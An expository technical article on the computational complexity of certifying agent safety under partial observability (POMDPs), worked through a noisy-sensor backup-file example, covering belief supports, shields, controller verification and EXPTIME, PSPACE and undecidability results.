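# Computational limits on certifying agent safety under partial observability

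## What it means to certify an agent whose state is partly hidden

Certifying an agent means showing by argument or calculation, before anyone relies on it, that it will not reach a harmful state. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a flight controller or a program with permission to delete files. Engineers have fast methods for certifying an agent when they know the system's exact state at every moment and can list all its possible states. Often they can do neither. In these partially observable settings, sensors err, logs are incomplete, and an agent that checks whether a file has a backup may get a wrong answer.

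The usual mathematical model for an agent whose state is partly hidden is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers worked out much of the theory. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set out the framework for artificial intelligence. Some questions about a POMDP can be answered quickly, while no algorithm can answer others. The difference can depend on details that look minor, so the definitions need care.

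### States, actions and observations

Suppose an agent manages a file that is equally likely to have a backup or not. The agent cannot check for the backup directly, but it can read a status light that shows green for "present" and red for "absent". Each reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The agent can delete the original file, which loses the data if there is no backup, or write a fresh copy to the backup location, which loses data if a backup is already there (for example, the only copy of an older version).

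If the agent could see the state, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for each action and pair of states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Here S = {present, absent, done, lost} and A = {read, delete, overwrite}. Reading leaves the state unchanged. Deleting leads from "present" to "done" and from "absent" to "lost", while overwriting leads from "present" to "lost" and from "absent" to "done". Both "done" and "lost" are final.

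A POMDP adds a finite set Z of observations and a second table of probabilities, O(z | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′. For the light, O(green | present, read) = 0.9 and O(green | absent, read) = 0.1. After a deletion or an overwrite, the agent sees nothing more. The model also needs a starting distribution b₀, which here assigns probability 1/2 each to "present" and "absent". *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version in which every state produces one fixed observation. The two versions are interchangeable because we can always make the last reading of the light part of the state.

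A policy is the agent's rule for acting. Formally, it is a function σ from histories to actions, where a history h = a₁z₁a₂z₂…aₜzₜ records everything the agent has done and seen so far. The policy can use nothing else. An agent that has seen green twice must therefore do the same thing whether or not the backup exists, because its history is the same in both cases.

### Beliefs and what they leave out

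The agent can still work out how likely each state is. Its belief b is the probability of each hidden state given the history, b(s) = Pr(s | h). Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after an action a and an observation z:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

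Reading the light does not change the backup, so in the example the sum is just the old belief. After one green reading, the probability that the backup is present is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

After a second green reading, putting 0.9 back into the formula gives a belief of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 81/82, or about 0.988. A third raises it to 729/730, or about 0.9986. A red reading cancels a green one, so if there have been k more green readings than red, the belief is 9^k / (9^k + 1).

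Kaelbling and colleagues worked through a problem with nearly the same structure. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it, hearing the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the door without the tiger earns a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, and each listen carries a penalty of 1. Starting from even odds, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, then open the door on the other side. When they cut the accuracy to 65%, the necessary lead rose to five. Worse sensors require more memory, and they knew of no general bound on how much more as a function of problem size.

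An agent needs to remember only its current belief, because no further detail of the history would improve its decisions. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. However, the standard fast methods for MDPs need a finite list of states, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Even the backup example, with its four states, produces a different belief for every whole number k.

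The belief support is a cruder summary that drops the probabilities and keeps only the set of states that are still possible, Supp(b) = {s : b(s) > 0}. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) uses sets of this kind. One can update them without any arithmetic on probabilities, by collecting every state that some currently possible state can lead to and then removing those that conflict with the observation. A POMDP with n states has at most 2^n − 1 supports, a large but finite number. In the backup example, the light can always be wrong, so the support is {present, absent} after one green reading and still {present, absent} after a thousand. Anyone who works with supports alone has to treat those two situations alike.

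### Safety, and why it is not enough

A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact: if a run violates the property, there is an identifiable point at which the violation occurs, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives a compact formula. With slightly different letters, a set L of infinite runs is a safety property if

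for every run w ∉ L there is a k such that, for every continuation v, w[1..k]·v ∉ L

where w[1..k] is the first k steps of w. For an agent with a set Bad of harmful states, L contains the runs that never enter Bad, which logicians write □¬Bad. In the example Bad = {lost}, and the irreparable point is the moment of the wrong deletion or overwrite.

Alpern and Schneider pointed out that a safety property, by definition, can never require anything to happen. An agent that reads the light forever never deletes or overwrites, and it loses data with probability 0, so it is perfectly safe but useless. The newsletter Computer Things makes the more general claim that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This is true only in worlds that don't change on their own (an autopilot that does nothing will crash), but much software works in such worlds, where a guarantee of safety alone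 is trivial to obtain.

Certification therefore has to cover some usefulness as well. A natural requirement is that the agent reach a set Good of desired states and avoid Bad until it does. Chakraborty and colleagues call this a reach-avoid objective and write it ¬Bad U Good, where U means "until". In Alpern and Schneider's terms, it combines a safety property with a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen. The backup agent has to reach "done" without a loss. No policy can guarantee this, because no number of readings brings the belief to 1. A policy can succeed with probability at least 0.99, but an agent that acts as soon as one colour leads by two succeeds with probability 81/82, which is slightly too low.

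### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who calls an agent "certifiably safe" may have any of three questions in mind.

1. Is this particular agent safe? The policy and the model are both given, and the task is to find the probability of harm.
2. Does any safe policy exist? Only the model is given, and the task is to find out whether anything at all could meet the requirement.
3. Can a monitor, with its own partial view of a run in progress, detect harm or prevent it?

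Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk study versions of the first two in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, calling them plan evaluation and plan existence.

Even in the backup example, these questions have different answers. Suppose a company deploys an agent that deletes after a single green reading and overwrites after a single red one. It loses data in 10% of runs, so it fails a requirement of 0.99, although a policy that meets the requirement exists. A monitor that sees the light and the agent's commands can work as a shield, a component that blocks actions while they are too risky. If it blocks any deletion or overwrite until one colour leads by three, and the agent keeps taking readings in the meantime, losses fall to 1 in 730. But the same monitor cannot detect a loss that has already happened. Two green readings followed by a deletion look the same whether or not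 there is a backup, so any alarm rule must respond the same way in both cases.

A hardness proof about one question is poor evidence about another. Checking whether a particular policy is safe may be easy even if it is impossible to decide in general whether a safe policy exists. A proof that some safe policy exists is also no evidence that the deployed agent follows it.

### Checking a controller that is fully known

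For a particular agent there is one case with a very good answer. Suppose the policy is a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a fixed, finite memory. It has a finite set N of memory nodes, a starting node, a rule act(n) for the action at node n, and a rule next(n, z) for the node that follows observation z. Once someone has fixed the controller, no choices remain. The pair (state of the world, node of the controller) moves at random with known probabilities, and this makes it a Markov chain, an MDP with only one option in every state:

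Pr[(s, n) → (s′, n′)] = P(s, act(n), s′) · Σ O(z | s′, act(n)), summed over all z with next(n, z) = n′

Let x(s, n) be the probability of ever reaching Bad from the pair (s, n). It is 1 if s is bad and 0 if the chain cannot reach Bad from there. Everywhere else it equals the average of x over the possible next pairs, weighted by their probabilities. This gives |S| × |N| linear equations, one for each pair, which can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the input. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) has a linear system of the same shape for a controller's expected reward.

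Here is the calculation for the controller that acts when one colour leads by two. Assume the backup is present, and let xₖ be the probability of a loss when green leads by k. Then x₂ = 0, because the agent deletes and all is well, and x₋₂ = 1, because it overwrites a good backup. In between,

- x₁ = 0.1·x₀
- x₀ = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₋₁
- x₋₁ = 0.9·x₀ + 0.1

Substituting the first and last lines into the middle one gives x₀ = 0.18·x₀ + 0.01, so x₀ = 1/82. By symmetry the answer is the same when the backup is absent. The controller loses data in about 1.2% of runs. Requiring a lead of three reduces this to 1/730, or about 0.14%, and raises the average number of readings only from 2.4 to 3.7.

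Partial observability has not made any of this harder. Littman and colleagues describe their results for fully observable worlds, but note that their proofs do not depend on the plan having access to the whole state. The controller acts on its observations, and the person checking it has the full model.

The full model is a strong assumption, though. If the light is really wrong in 20% of readings, the controller with a lead of three loses data in 1 in 65 runs, and its guarantee of 0.99 is false. If the light is stuck, so that every reading repeats the first, three green readings give no more evidence than one, and the loss rate returns to 10%. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, found similar sensitivity in First Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best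 strategy wins with probability 0.63. When they let the probability of each face vary by up to 1/36 around 1/6, the win probability that a player can guarantee fell to 0.43.

### Large agents in large worlds

The bound is polynomial in the number of states and the number of nodes, but both numbers are unmanageable for a large neural network working in a realistic world. First Orchard has only four trees with four pieces of fruit each, one raven and one die, yet Volk and colleagues' model of it has around 22,500 states. If the backup agent looks after 60 files, each with or without a backup, there are 2^60 combinations, more than 10^18. The number of nodes can be far larger. A language model running on a computer with fixed memory is technically a finite-state controller, but if it reads up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has around 10^500,000 possible inputs.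 In the worst case each input needs its own node, which would make the equations impossible to write down in practice.

Programmers describe such systems with rules for how each variable changes rather than by listing every state, and a network's weights are also a compact description of its behaviour. Checking a compactly described system can still be hard. Littman and colleagues proved that for a compactly described world and a plan with loops, deciding whether the plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

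The proof takes any program that uses a limited amount of memory and treats each possible content of that memory as one state of the world. The only action is "run one more step". The plan that repeats this action reaches the goal exactly when the program ends in its accepting state, so a fast way to evaluate plans would also quickly predict the outcome of every such program. The same construction covers safety if the accepting state is labeled "lost". It involves no randomness, choice between actions, or hidden information, so the number of states is enough to make the problem hard.

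If runs are limited in length, we can estimate an agent's loss rate by running it many times and counting the losses. After 299 independent runs without a loss, we can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a loss. In both cases, the conclusion holds only for situations like those in the test. This evidence is useful but statistical. Chakraborty and colleagues use sampling to propose actions and build a finite-state controller from them, but their guarantee comes from a separate exact check of that controller.

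### Complexity classes and what they rule out

Theorems about these problems usually place them in complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. For example, plan evaluation in compactly described worlds is PSPACE-complete.

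| Class | Which problems belong to it | Does hardness for the class rule out a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those with a polynomial-time algorithm | No |
| NP | Those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Only if P ≠ NP |
| PSPACE | Those that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| EXPTIME | Those that an algorithm can solve in time 2^p(n), for inputs of size n and some polynomial p | Yes |
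| NEXP | Those where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Yes |

Each class contains the ones above it. Complexity theorists have proved that P differs from EXPTIME, and therefore from NEXP. Most expect P to differ from NP and PSPACE too, but no one has proved it. So an EXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems that conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that the class differs from P.

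Littman and colleagues showed that, in a world with an explicit list of states, deciding whether a good enough controller of limited size exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the controller itself serves as a short proof, which anyone can check with the linear equations above.

Without a limit on controller size, the search may never end. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy keeps the probability of avoiding Bad forever above a given threshold, then some finite-state controller does too. A program can therefore go through the controllers in order of increasing size, check each in polynomial time and stop at the first success. If no such controller exists, the program runs forever. The problem of determining whether one exists is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

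The qualification "in every case" is also important for hardness theorems, which concern the worst inputs of a general problem. Other inputs may be easy. The backup example is a POMDP, and evaluating a controller for it took only three linear equations.

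## Proofs about safety with certainty for one agent

When an agent has to succeed with at least a given probability, such as 0.99, the search for a suitable controller may never end. But an algorithm can always determine whether some policy meets the strictest requirement, that harm have probability 0, if the model lists all its states. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states.

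### Why the probabilities drop out

A policy is almost-surely safe if it avoids Bad with probability 1. In general, probability 1 is weaker than certainty. For example, someone who rolls a die until a six comes up will stop with probability 1, although an endless run without a six is possible.

For safety this gap disappears, because a policy is almost-surely safe exactly when no possible run under it reaches Bad, as Chatterjee and colleagues note in their 2009 paper on POMDPs. If a possible run enters Bad, it does so at some step k, and every step up to that point has positive probability. If η is the smallest nonzero probability of any single step in the model, the run up to step k has probability at least η^k, which is greater than 0, so the policy is not almost-surely safe. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because every action the agent might pick has to be safe. The agent could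 therefore settle on any one of them in advance.

The answer therefore depends only on which steps are possible. It is the same whether the status light is wrong in 10% of readings or 20%. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give this robustness to errors in the probabilities as a reason to study such questions. However, if the model gives probability 0 to an event that actually happens once in a million times, the answer can change from "yes" to "no".

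### The belief-support construction

Since the exact probabilities don't matter, the agent needs to remember only its belief support, the set of states that are still possible. If the current support is B, then action a and observation z lead to

B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′, a) > 0}

This turns the problem into a game with no hidden information. The positions are the nonempty sets of states. The agent picks an action, and an opponent picks any observation for which B′ is not empty. The opponent can replace chance because a policy that must never fail has to work for every possible observation, whether it is picked by chance or by an opponent.

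Doyen and Raskin, in *Games with Imperfect Information*, a tutorial, describe the standard way to solve such a game:

1. List all nonempty sets of states and delete every set that contains a bad state.
2. For each remaining set, look for an action that can lead only to other remaining sets. Delete the sets that have no such action.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

After i passes, the remaining sets are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least i more steps. The list is finite, so the procedure stops. A safe policy exists if and only if the set of possible starting states remains at the end. The agent can then stay safe by always choosing an action that leads only to remaining sets. A shield can use the same list to block any action that could lead to a set outside it.

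The backup example has four states and so 15 nonempty sets. Eight contain "lost" and are removed, which leaves seven. From {present, absent}, deleting or overwriting leads to {done, lost}, which has been removed, but reading the light leads back to {present, absent}. The other six sets also have a safe action, so the first pass removes no more sets and the answer is "yes". The safe policy is to read the light forever.

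To illustrate the deletions, suppose the agent can read the light at most twice and must then delete or overwrite. The state now includes the number of readings left. The table shows what happens to the sets in which the agent still cannot tell whether the backup is present.

| Readings left | Light with a 10% error rate | Perfect light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deleted in pass 1 | Deleted in pass 1 |
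| 1 | Deleted in pass 2 | Survives |
| 2 (the start) | Deleted in pass 3 | Survives |

With no readings left, either action might lose data, so the first pass removes the set. A noisy reading rules out neither state, so the only safe move from the set with one reading left leads to the set just removed. The starting set is removed one pass later, so no policy is safe. A limit of a thousand readings would only delay its removal to pass 1,001. A perfect light, by contrast, splits the starting set into {present} and {absent}, each of which has a safe action.

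### Reaching a goal as well

If there is no limit on readings, certification must include a usefulness requirement, so the agent should reach "done" with probability 1 as well as never lose data. The algorithm then also checks that the goal is reachable through safe actions from every state in every surviving set. It deletes the sets that fail, which may leave other sets without a safe action, so it repeats both checks until no more sets are deleted. With the noisy light, the only safe action at the start is to read, which never leads to "done", so the answer is "no". With the perfect light, the agent finishes in two steps.

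For goals of this kind, an agent can sometimes win with probability 1 but not with certainty. Doyen and Raskin give the example of a game that starts with three coins, two heads up and one tails up. The player cannot see the coins, but is told the number of heads after each round. In each round she names a coin to turn over, and her opponent may then swap the other two. She wants three heads and must never produce three tails. An opponent who could predict her choices could prevent her from ever getting three heads. But if she names a coin at random, and turns the same coin back if it was the wrong one, she has a 1/3 chance of winning every two rounds. She therefore wins with probability 1 and never risks three tails.

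The check has to cover individual states because the sets carry no probabilities. Suppose a server is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound server runs forever, while a faulty one crashes each day with probability 1/2, so the server has a 50% chance of never crashing. The two look the same until a crash. In the game on sets, though, {sound, faulty} leads each day either back to itself or to {crashed}, and treating this as a random process wrongly implies that a crash is bound to come. Chatterjee and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that the set construction alone cannot decide whether an agent has a positive chance of staying safe forever. Their correct test is whether the agent has a positive probability of reaching, without harm on the way, a state from which some policy is certainly safe.

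### How many sets there are

A model with n states has 2^n − 1 nonempty sets of states. For 20 states that is 1,048,575, which a laptop can handle easily. For 300 states it is about 2 × 10^90, more than any computer could list. Even the board game First Orchard needs a model with far more than 300 states.

An algorithm often needs only the sets that can arise. In the backup example, only two of the 15 sets can arise from {present, absent} with the noisy light, and six with the perfect one. Any subset of a safe set is also safe, since knowing more cannot hurt the agent, so some solvers store only the largest safe sets. Doyen and Raskin show that even then a single pass can take exponential time.

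### Why no algorithm is always fast

The deletion procedure takes time proportional to the size of the game on sets, so almost-sure safety is in EXPTIME. The problem is also EXPTIME-hard, and the proof comes from work on games in which a player sees only part of the position. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) analyses the hardest games of this kind. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives the full proof for games with an explicit list of positions.

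The proof translates a standard EXPTIME-complete problem into a small game with hidden information. The problem involves a program with polynomially many memory cells. An agent picks the next instruction at some steps, and an opponent picks it at the others. The agent wins if the program ends by accepting, and the problem is to decide whether the agent can force a win.

If the program's memory has 100 cells and each holds one of three symbols, there are 3^100 possible contents, or about 5 × 10^47, which is too many for the game to have a position for each. Instead, the game tracks a single cell, which the opponent secretly chooses at the start. The hidden part of the position records which cell it is and what it contains, so it has only 300 possible values. The agent can see the current instruction and the place in memory where the program is working.

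At each of its turns, the agent must announce the symbols that the program is reading. It loses if it is wrong about the watched cell. Because the agent doesn't know which cell that is, a mistake about any cell makes it lose in some possible run. It therefore has to track the entire memory and run the program correctly, so it can win the small game if and only if it can win the original one.

This argument concerns reaching a goal. Berwanger and Doyen (2008) wrote that the corresponding question for safety had remained open, and they settled it in *On the Power of Imperfect Information* by showing that safety games with hidden information are EXPTIME-complete. The result also applies to almost-sure safety in POMDPs because chance and an opponent are interchangeable for that objective.

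Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) turn the watched-cell game into a safety POMDP more directly. They replace the opponent's choices with random ones and add a step counter so that the program always accepts or rejects. Acceptance restarts the program, and rejection is the bad state. An agent that can force acceptance stays safe forever. Any other agent has at least a fixed positive chance of rejection in each round, so it eventually fails with probability 1. The best achievable probability of staying safe forever in these POMDPs is therefore either 1 or 0, and even a very rough estimate of it would solve an EXPTIME-complete problem.

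Almost-sure safety therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this conclusion depends on no unproved assumption.

### Policies that need enormous memories

Even when a safe policy exists, it may be too large to write down. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a family of worlds made of loops. In one of them, the agent lands in one of ten loops and cannot tell which. The numbers of positions in the loops are the first ten primes, from 2 to 29. At each step, the agent returns to a recognisable starting point with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves one position along. It has ten numbered actions and a reset. Action i is fatal at the last position of loop i. The reset is fatal everywhere except at the last position of a loop.

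An agent that counts its steps can nearly always find a safe action by picking a number i for which loop i cannot be at its last position. But after 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 29 = 6,469,693,230 steps, every loop would be at its last position, so only the reset is safe. The world has 131 states, yet any controller with fewer than about 6.5 billion memory nodes eventually fails.

The example also shows that requiring certainty can rule out a controller that would never fail in practice. The agent stays in the loops for more than 100 steps on fewer than one in 10^30 visits, but a controller that counts only to 100 still does not meet the requirement.

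### Easier questions and shorter descriptions

Some related questions are much easier. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can reach a given state with positive probability is NLOGSPACE-complete. NLOGSPACE is a class inside P that contains problems such as finding a path in a graph. This question only requires finding a path in the graph that has an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action can lead from s to s′. If a path runs from the start to the target, an agent that picks its actions at random will follow it with positive probability, whatever it sees.

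This gives a test for safety that takes little computation. If no path leads to Bad, every policy is safe. The test does not help with the backup agent, because a single deletion leads from "absent" to "lost".

An agent with no observations is an intermediate case. Its policy is a fixed sequence of actions, and each action leads from one set of possible states to exactly one other set. A program can search for a safe path through these sets while storing only a few at a time, so polynomial memory is enough. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) lists the problem as PSPACE-complete for safety, and *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) does the same for reaching a goal with probability 1. Removing every sensor makes it easier to decide whether a safe policy exists, because there are fewer policies to consider, but it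 also makes it more likely that none does.

Safety is also easier to decide in worlds that never return to an earlier state. The corresponding questions for games without cycles are PSPACE-complete, according to *The Complexity Partial Observation Parity Games*. The two-reading version of the backup example is such a world, since each reading leaves one fewer.

All of these results measure the input by the number of states. Engineers usually describe a system by its variables and the rules that change them, and this makes the input much shorter. With n yes/no variables there are 2^n states and about 2^(2^n) sets of states. With 60 such variables, for example one for whether each of 60 files has a backup, the number of sets has about 3.5 × 10^17 digits. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, worked out what this does to the question of whether some policy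 reaches a goal with probability 1:

| What the agent can observe | States listed one by one | Variables and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Nothing | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | EXPTIME-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory, and 2-EXPTIME allows time 2^(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p. In every row, the short description raises the complexity by one exponential. Rintanen's proof for partial observation uses the watched cell again. In a memory of a million cells, 20 yes/no variables can record which cell is watched, so a short description can force the agent to keep track of a large memory.

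### Goals that concern the whole future

Some requirements are about what happens in the long run. A Büchi objective requires that something good happen infinitely often, for example that an agent never stop making new backups. A coBüchi objective requires that the system eventually settle into a set of acceptable states and stay there. Parity objectives, which cover both and much more, give each state a number and require that the smallest number that occurs infinitely often be even. The table combines the results of Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) with those of Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol. The undecidable cases go back to Baier, Bertrand and Größer.

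| Goal | With probability 1 | With positive probability | If only finite-state controllers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete | No change |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | No change |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete for both |
| coBüchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete for both |
| Parity | Undecidable | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete for both |

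A variation on the backup example shows why memory matters. Suppose the agent receives an endless series of files and must finish infinitely many of them while losing only finitely many. This is a parity objective in which a loss gets the number 1, a success 2 and a reading 3. An agent with unlimited memory can meet it with probability 1 by acting on the k-th file once one colour leads by k. The chance of losing the k-th file is then 1/(9^k + 1), and these chances add up to about 0.11. A finite-state controller cannot keep raising the required lead. If it finishes infinitely many files, its risk per file never falls below some fixed positive level, so it loses infinitely many.

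So the restriction to finite memory makes the problem decidable partly by changing the answer. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol defend the restriction by noting, correctly, that any controller an engineer can build has finite memory. But the answer can then be "no" even when an excellent finite-memory controller exists. For example, a controller that always waits for a lead of 20 fails the requirement, even though it loses only about one file in 10^19.

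Belief supports are also not enough to decide these questions. For some coBüchi objectives, a finite-state controller succeeds with probability 1, but no controller that remembers only the belief support does. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol prove that if some finite-state controller succeeds with probability 1 on a parity objective with d priorities in a world with n states, then one with at most 2^(3dn) memory nodes does too.

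### From the worst case to a particular system

EXPTIME-hardness is a worst-case result. It implies only that any algorithm that is always right takes more than 2^(n^c) steps, for some fixed c > 0, on infinitely many POMDPs. It does not identify those POMDPs, and no single POMDP is hard in this sense, because the correct answer for a particular robot or software agent is a fixed "yes" or "no". If the deletion procedure finishes, its answer is right for that agent's model, regardless of the hardness result.

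The hard cases in the proofs have unusual structures that real systems may not contain, such as a secretly watched memory cell or a set of loops with prime lengths. The agent with 60 files has an unmanageable number of sets to consider, but if the files don't affect one another, its problem splits into 60 separate problems with four states each. A shared limit on the number of readings would make these problems depend on one another again. Observations that regularly reveal the true state can also make a problem much easier. An engineer has to find such simplifying structure in the particular system. If a solver runs out of time, that is not evidence that the system is dangerous or safe.

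A "no" answer rules out only perfect safety. With a noisy light and a limit of a thousand readings, the deletion procedure correctly returns "no", but an agent that waits for a lead of three would lose data in only about 1 run in 730.

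## Proofs about safety with high probability for one agent

No number of readings from a noisy status light brings certainty, so a backup agent that has to finish can't guarantee that it will never lose data, but it can make the risk arbitrarily small. If it acts once one colour has appeared k more times than the other, it finishes with probability 1 and loses data with probability 1/(9^k + 1). The risk is about 1 in 530,000 for a lead of six and about 1 in 3.5 billion for a lead of ten, which takes only 12.5 readings on average.

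A goal is limit-sure if policies exist that achieve it with probability as close to 1 as desired, even if no single policy achieves it with probability exactly 1. For the backup agent, finishing without a loss is limit-sure but not almost-sure. Certifiers usually ask instead whether some policy succeeds with at least a given probability, such as 0.99. This is harder in general than deciding whether some policy succeeds with probability 1, even though it demands less of the agent. When runs have no time limit, no algorithm can answer it in every case.

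### Runs with a time limit

Suppose the agent may take at most N readings before it has to act. Its best strategy is to follow the majority, deleting if most readings were green, overwriting if most were red, and picking either action after a tie. This succeeds with probability 0.9 for one reading, 0.972 for three or four, and 0.9914 for five. Guaranteeing success with probability at least 0.99 therefore requires a limit of at least five readings.

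A program can answer every question of this kind by searching the tree of possible histories. After a given history, the best chance of success is that of the best action, and each action's chance is an average over the observations that might follow. The program can search one branch at a time and store only that branch, so it needs only polynomial memory if the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the model. But it may need a great deal of time, since three actions and two observations give 6^30 histories of 30 steps, or about 2 × 10^23.

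Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The proof starts from a game in which a player and an opponent take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The player wins if the formula comes out true, and deciding whether she can always win is PSPACE-complete.

The game becomes a POMDP when the agent takes the player's role and coin flips replace the opponent. The agent sees every value as it is set. Afterwards it must restate the values clause by clause, and it fails if any clause is false under the values it states. As in the watched-cell proof for almost-sure safety, the model stores the value of only one variable, without revealing which one, and the agent also fails if it misstates that value. Since any lie could make it fail, the agent can succeed with probability 1 only if it can win the game honestly.

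### Policies with no short description

A table that lists what to do after every sequence of observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. For two colours and 60 steps, it has about 2.3 × 10^18 entries. The backup agent doesn't need the table, because it only has to remember how many more green readings it has had than red. But such a shortcut is not always available. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, cite a second result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, that optimal policies do not always have a description of polynomial size unless PSPACE = Σ₂P.

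Σ₂P is the class of questions of the form "is there a short x such that every short y passes a quick test?" Most theorists expect it to be smaller than PSPACE. If winning policies always had short descriptions, the question about the formula game would take this form: is there a short policy that wins against every sequence of opposing moves? Every problem in PSPACE would then be in Σ₂P. The argument applies to any description from which the agent can quickly compute its next action, whether a table or the weights of a neural network.

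Golowich and colleagues extended this result to approximately optimal policies. Under a similar assumption about larger complexity classes, some of these policies have no description of even quasipolynomial length, such as n^(log n). A certifier could therefore have a proof that a good policy exists even if no version of it is small enough to install.

### Approximate answers

The formula game shows only that very precise answers are hard to compute. An agent that cannot always win may lose on just one of exponentially many sequences of coin flips. The proof therefore shows that it is hard to distinguish a success probability of 1 from a very slightly lower probability, a difference that would not matter to a certifier.

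Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that approximate answers are also hard to compute. Their simplest construction, for an agent that observes nothing, starts with a formula of m clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₄". In each round, the process picks one clause at random, and the agent then sets all the variables in order without knowing which clause was picked. If that clause is false, the agent enters a permanent failure state. Otherwise the next round begins, and the agent succeeds if it gets through m² rounds.

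If some assignment makes every clause true, the agent can repeat it and succeed with probability 1. Otherwise every assignment makes at least one clause false, so each round carries a risk of at least 1/m, and the chance of surviving all the rounds is at most

(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m)

With 20 clauses, the best success probability is either 1 or less than 1 in 480 million. If an algorithm could tell these cases apart in polynomial time, P would equal NP. The same is true of the chance of avoiding the failure state for that many steps, so bounded safety is just as hard to estimate.

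For agents that receive observations, the corresponding condition is P = PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues start from formula games in which the player's best chance of winning is either very close to 1 or very close to 0, and repeat the game many times. An agent caught in a lie can earn nothing in later rounds. With n variables, 100n rounds and a suitable choice of game, their bounds put the best expected reward either above 49.9% of the maximum or below 1.1%, so an estimate accurate to within 20 percentage points would distinguish the two cases. Golowich and colleagues cite this as one of several proofs that achieving a constant additive error is PSPACE-hard.

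The difficulty remains even when the agent is restricted to simple policies, such as those that react only to the latest observation. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy of this type that is at least as good as the average one.

These are again worst-case results, and some one-sided bounds are quick to compute. For example, an agent that sees the whole state does at least as well as one that sees only part of it, so the first agent's success probability is an upper bound on the second's.

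### Runs without a time limit

The threshold question becomes undecidable when runs can be arbitrarily long, even for agents that observe nothing. Chatterjee and Chmelík note that a POMDP with a single observation is the same as a probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols and moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. The symbols here are the agent's actions.

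Let M_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, let π be the starting distribution, and let f be a vector with a 1 for each good state and a 0 for every other state. The sequence a₁a₂…aₘ ends in a good state with probability

πᵀ M_a₁ M_a₂ … M_aₘ f

The threshold question is whether some product of this form, of any length, exceeds a given number λ. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that no algorithm can always answer it. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found an independent proof in 1989, which Madani, Hanks and Condon applied to planning in 2003. In *The Unbounded Power of Randomness* (2009), Lipton recalls that he first guessed the problem was decidable.

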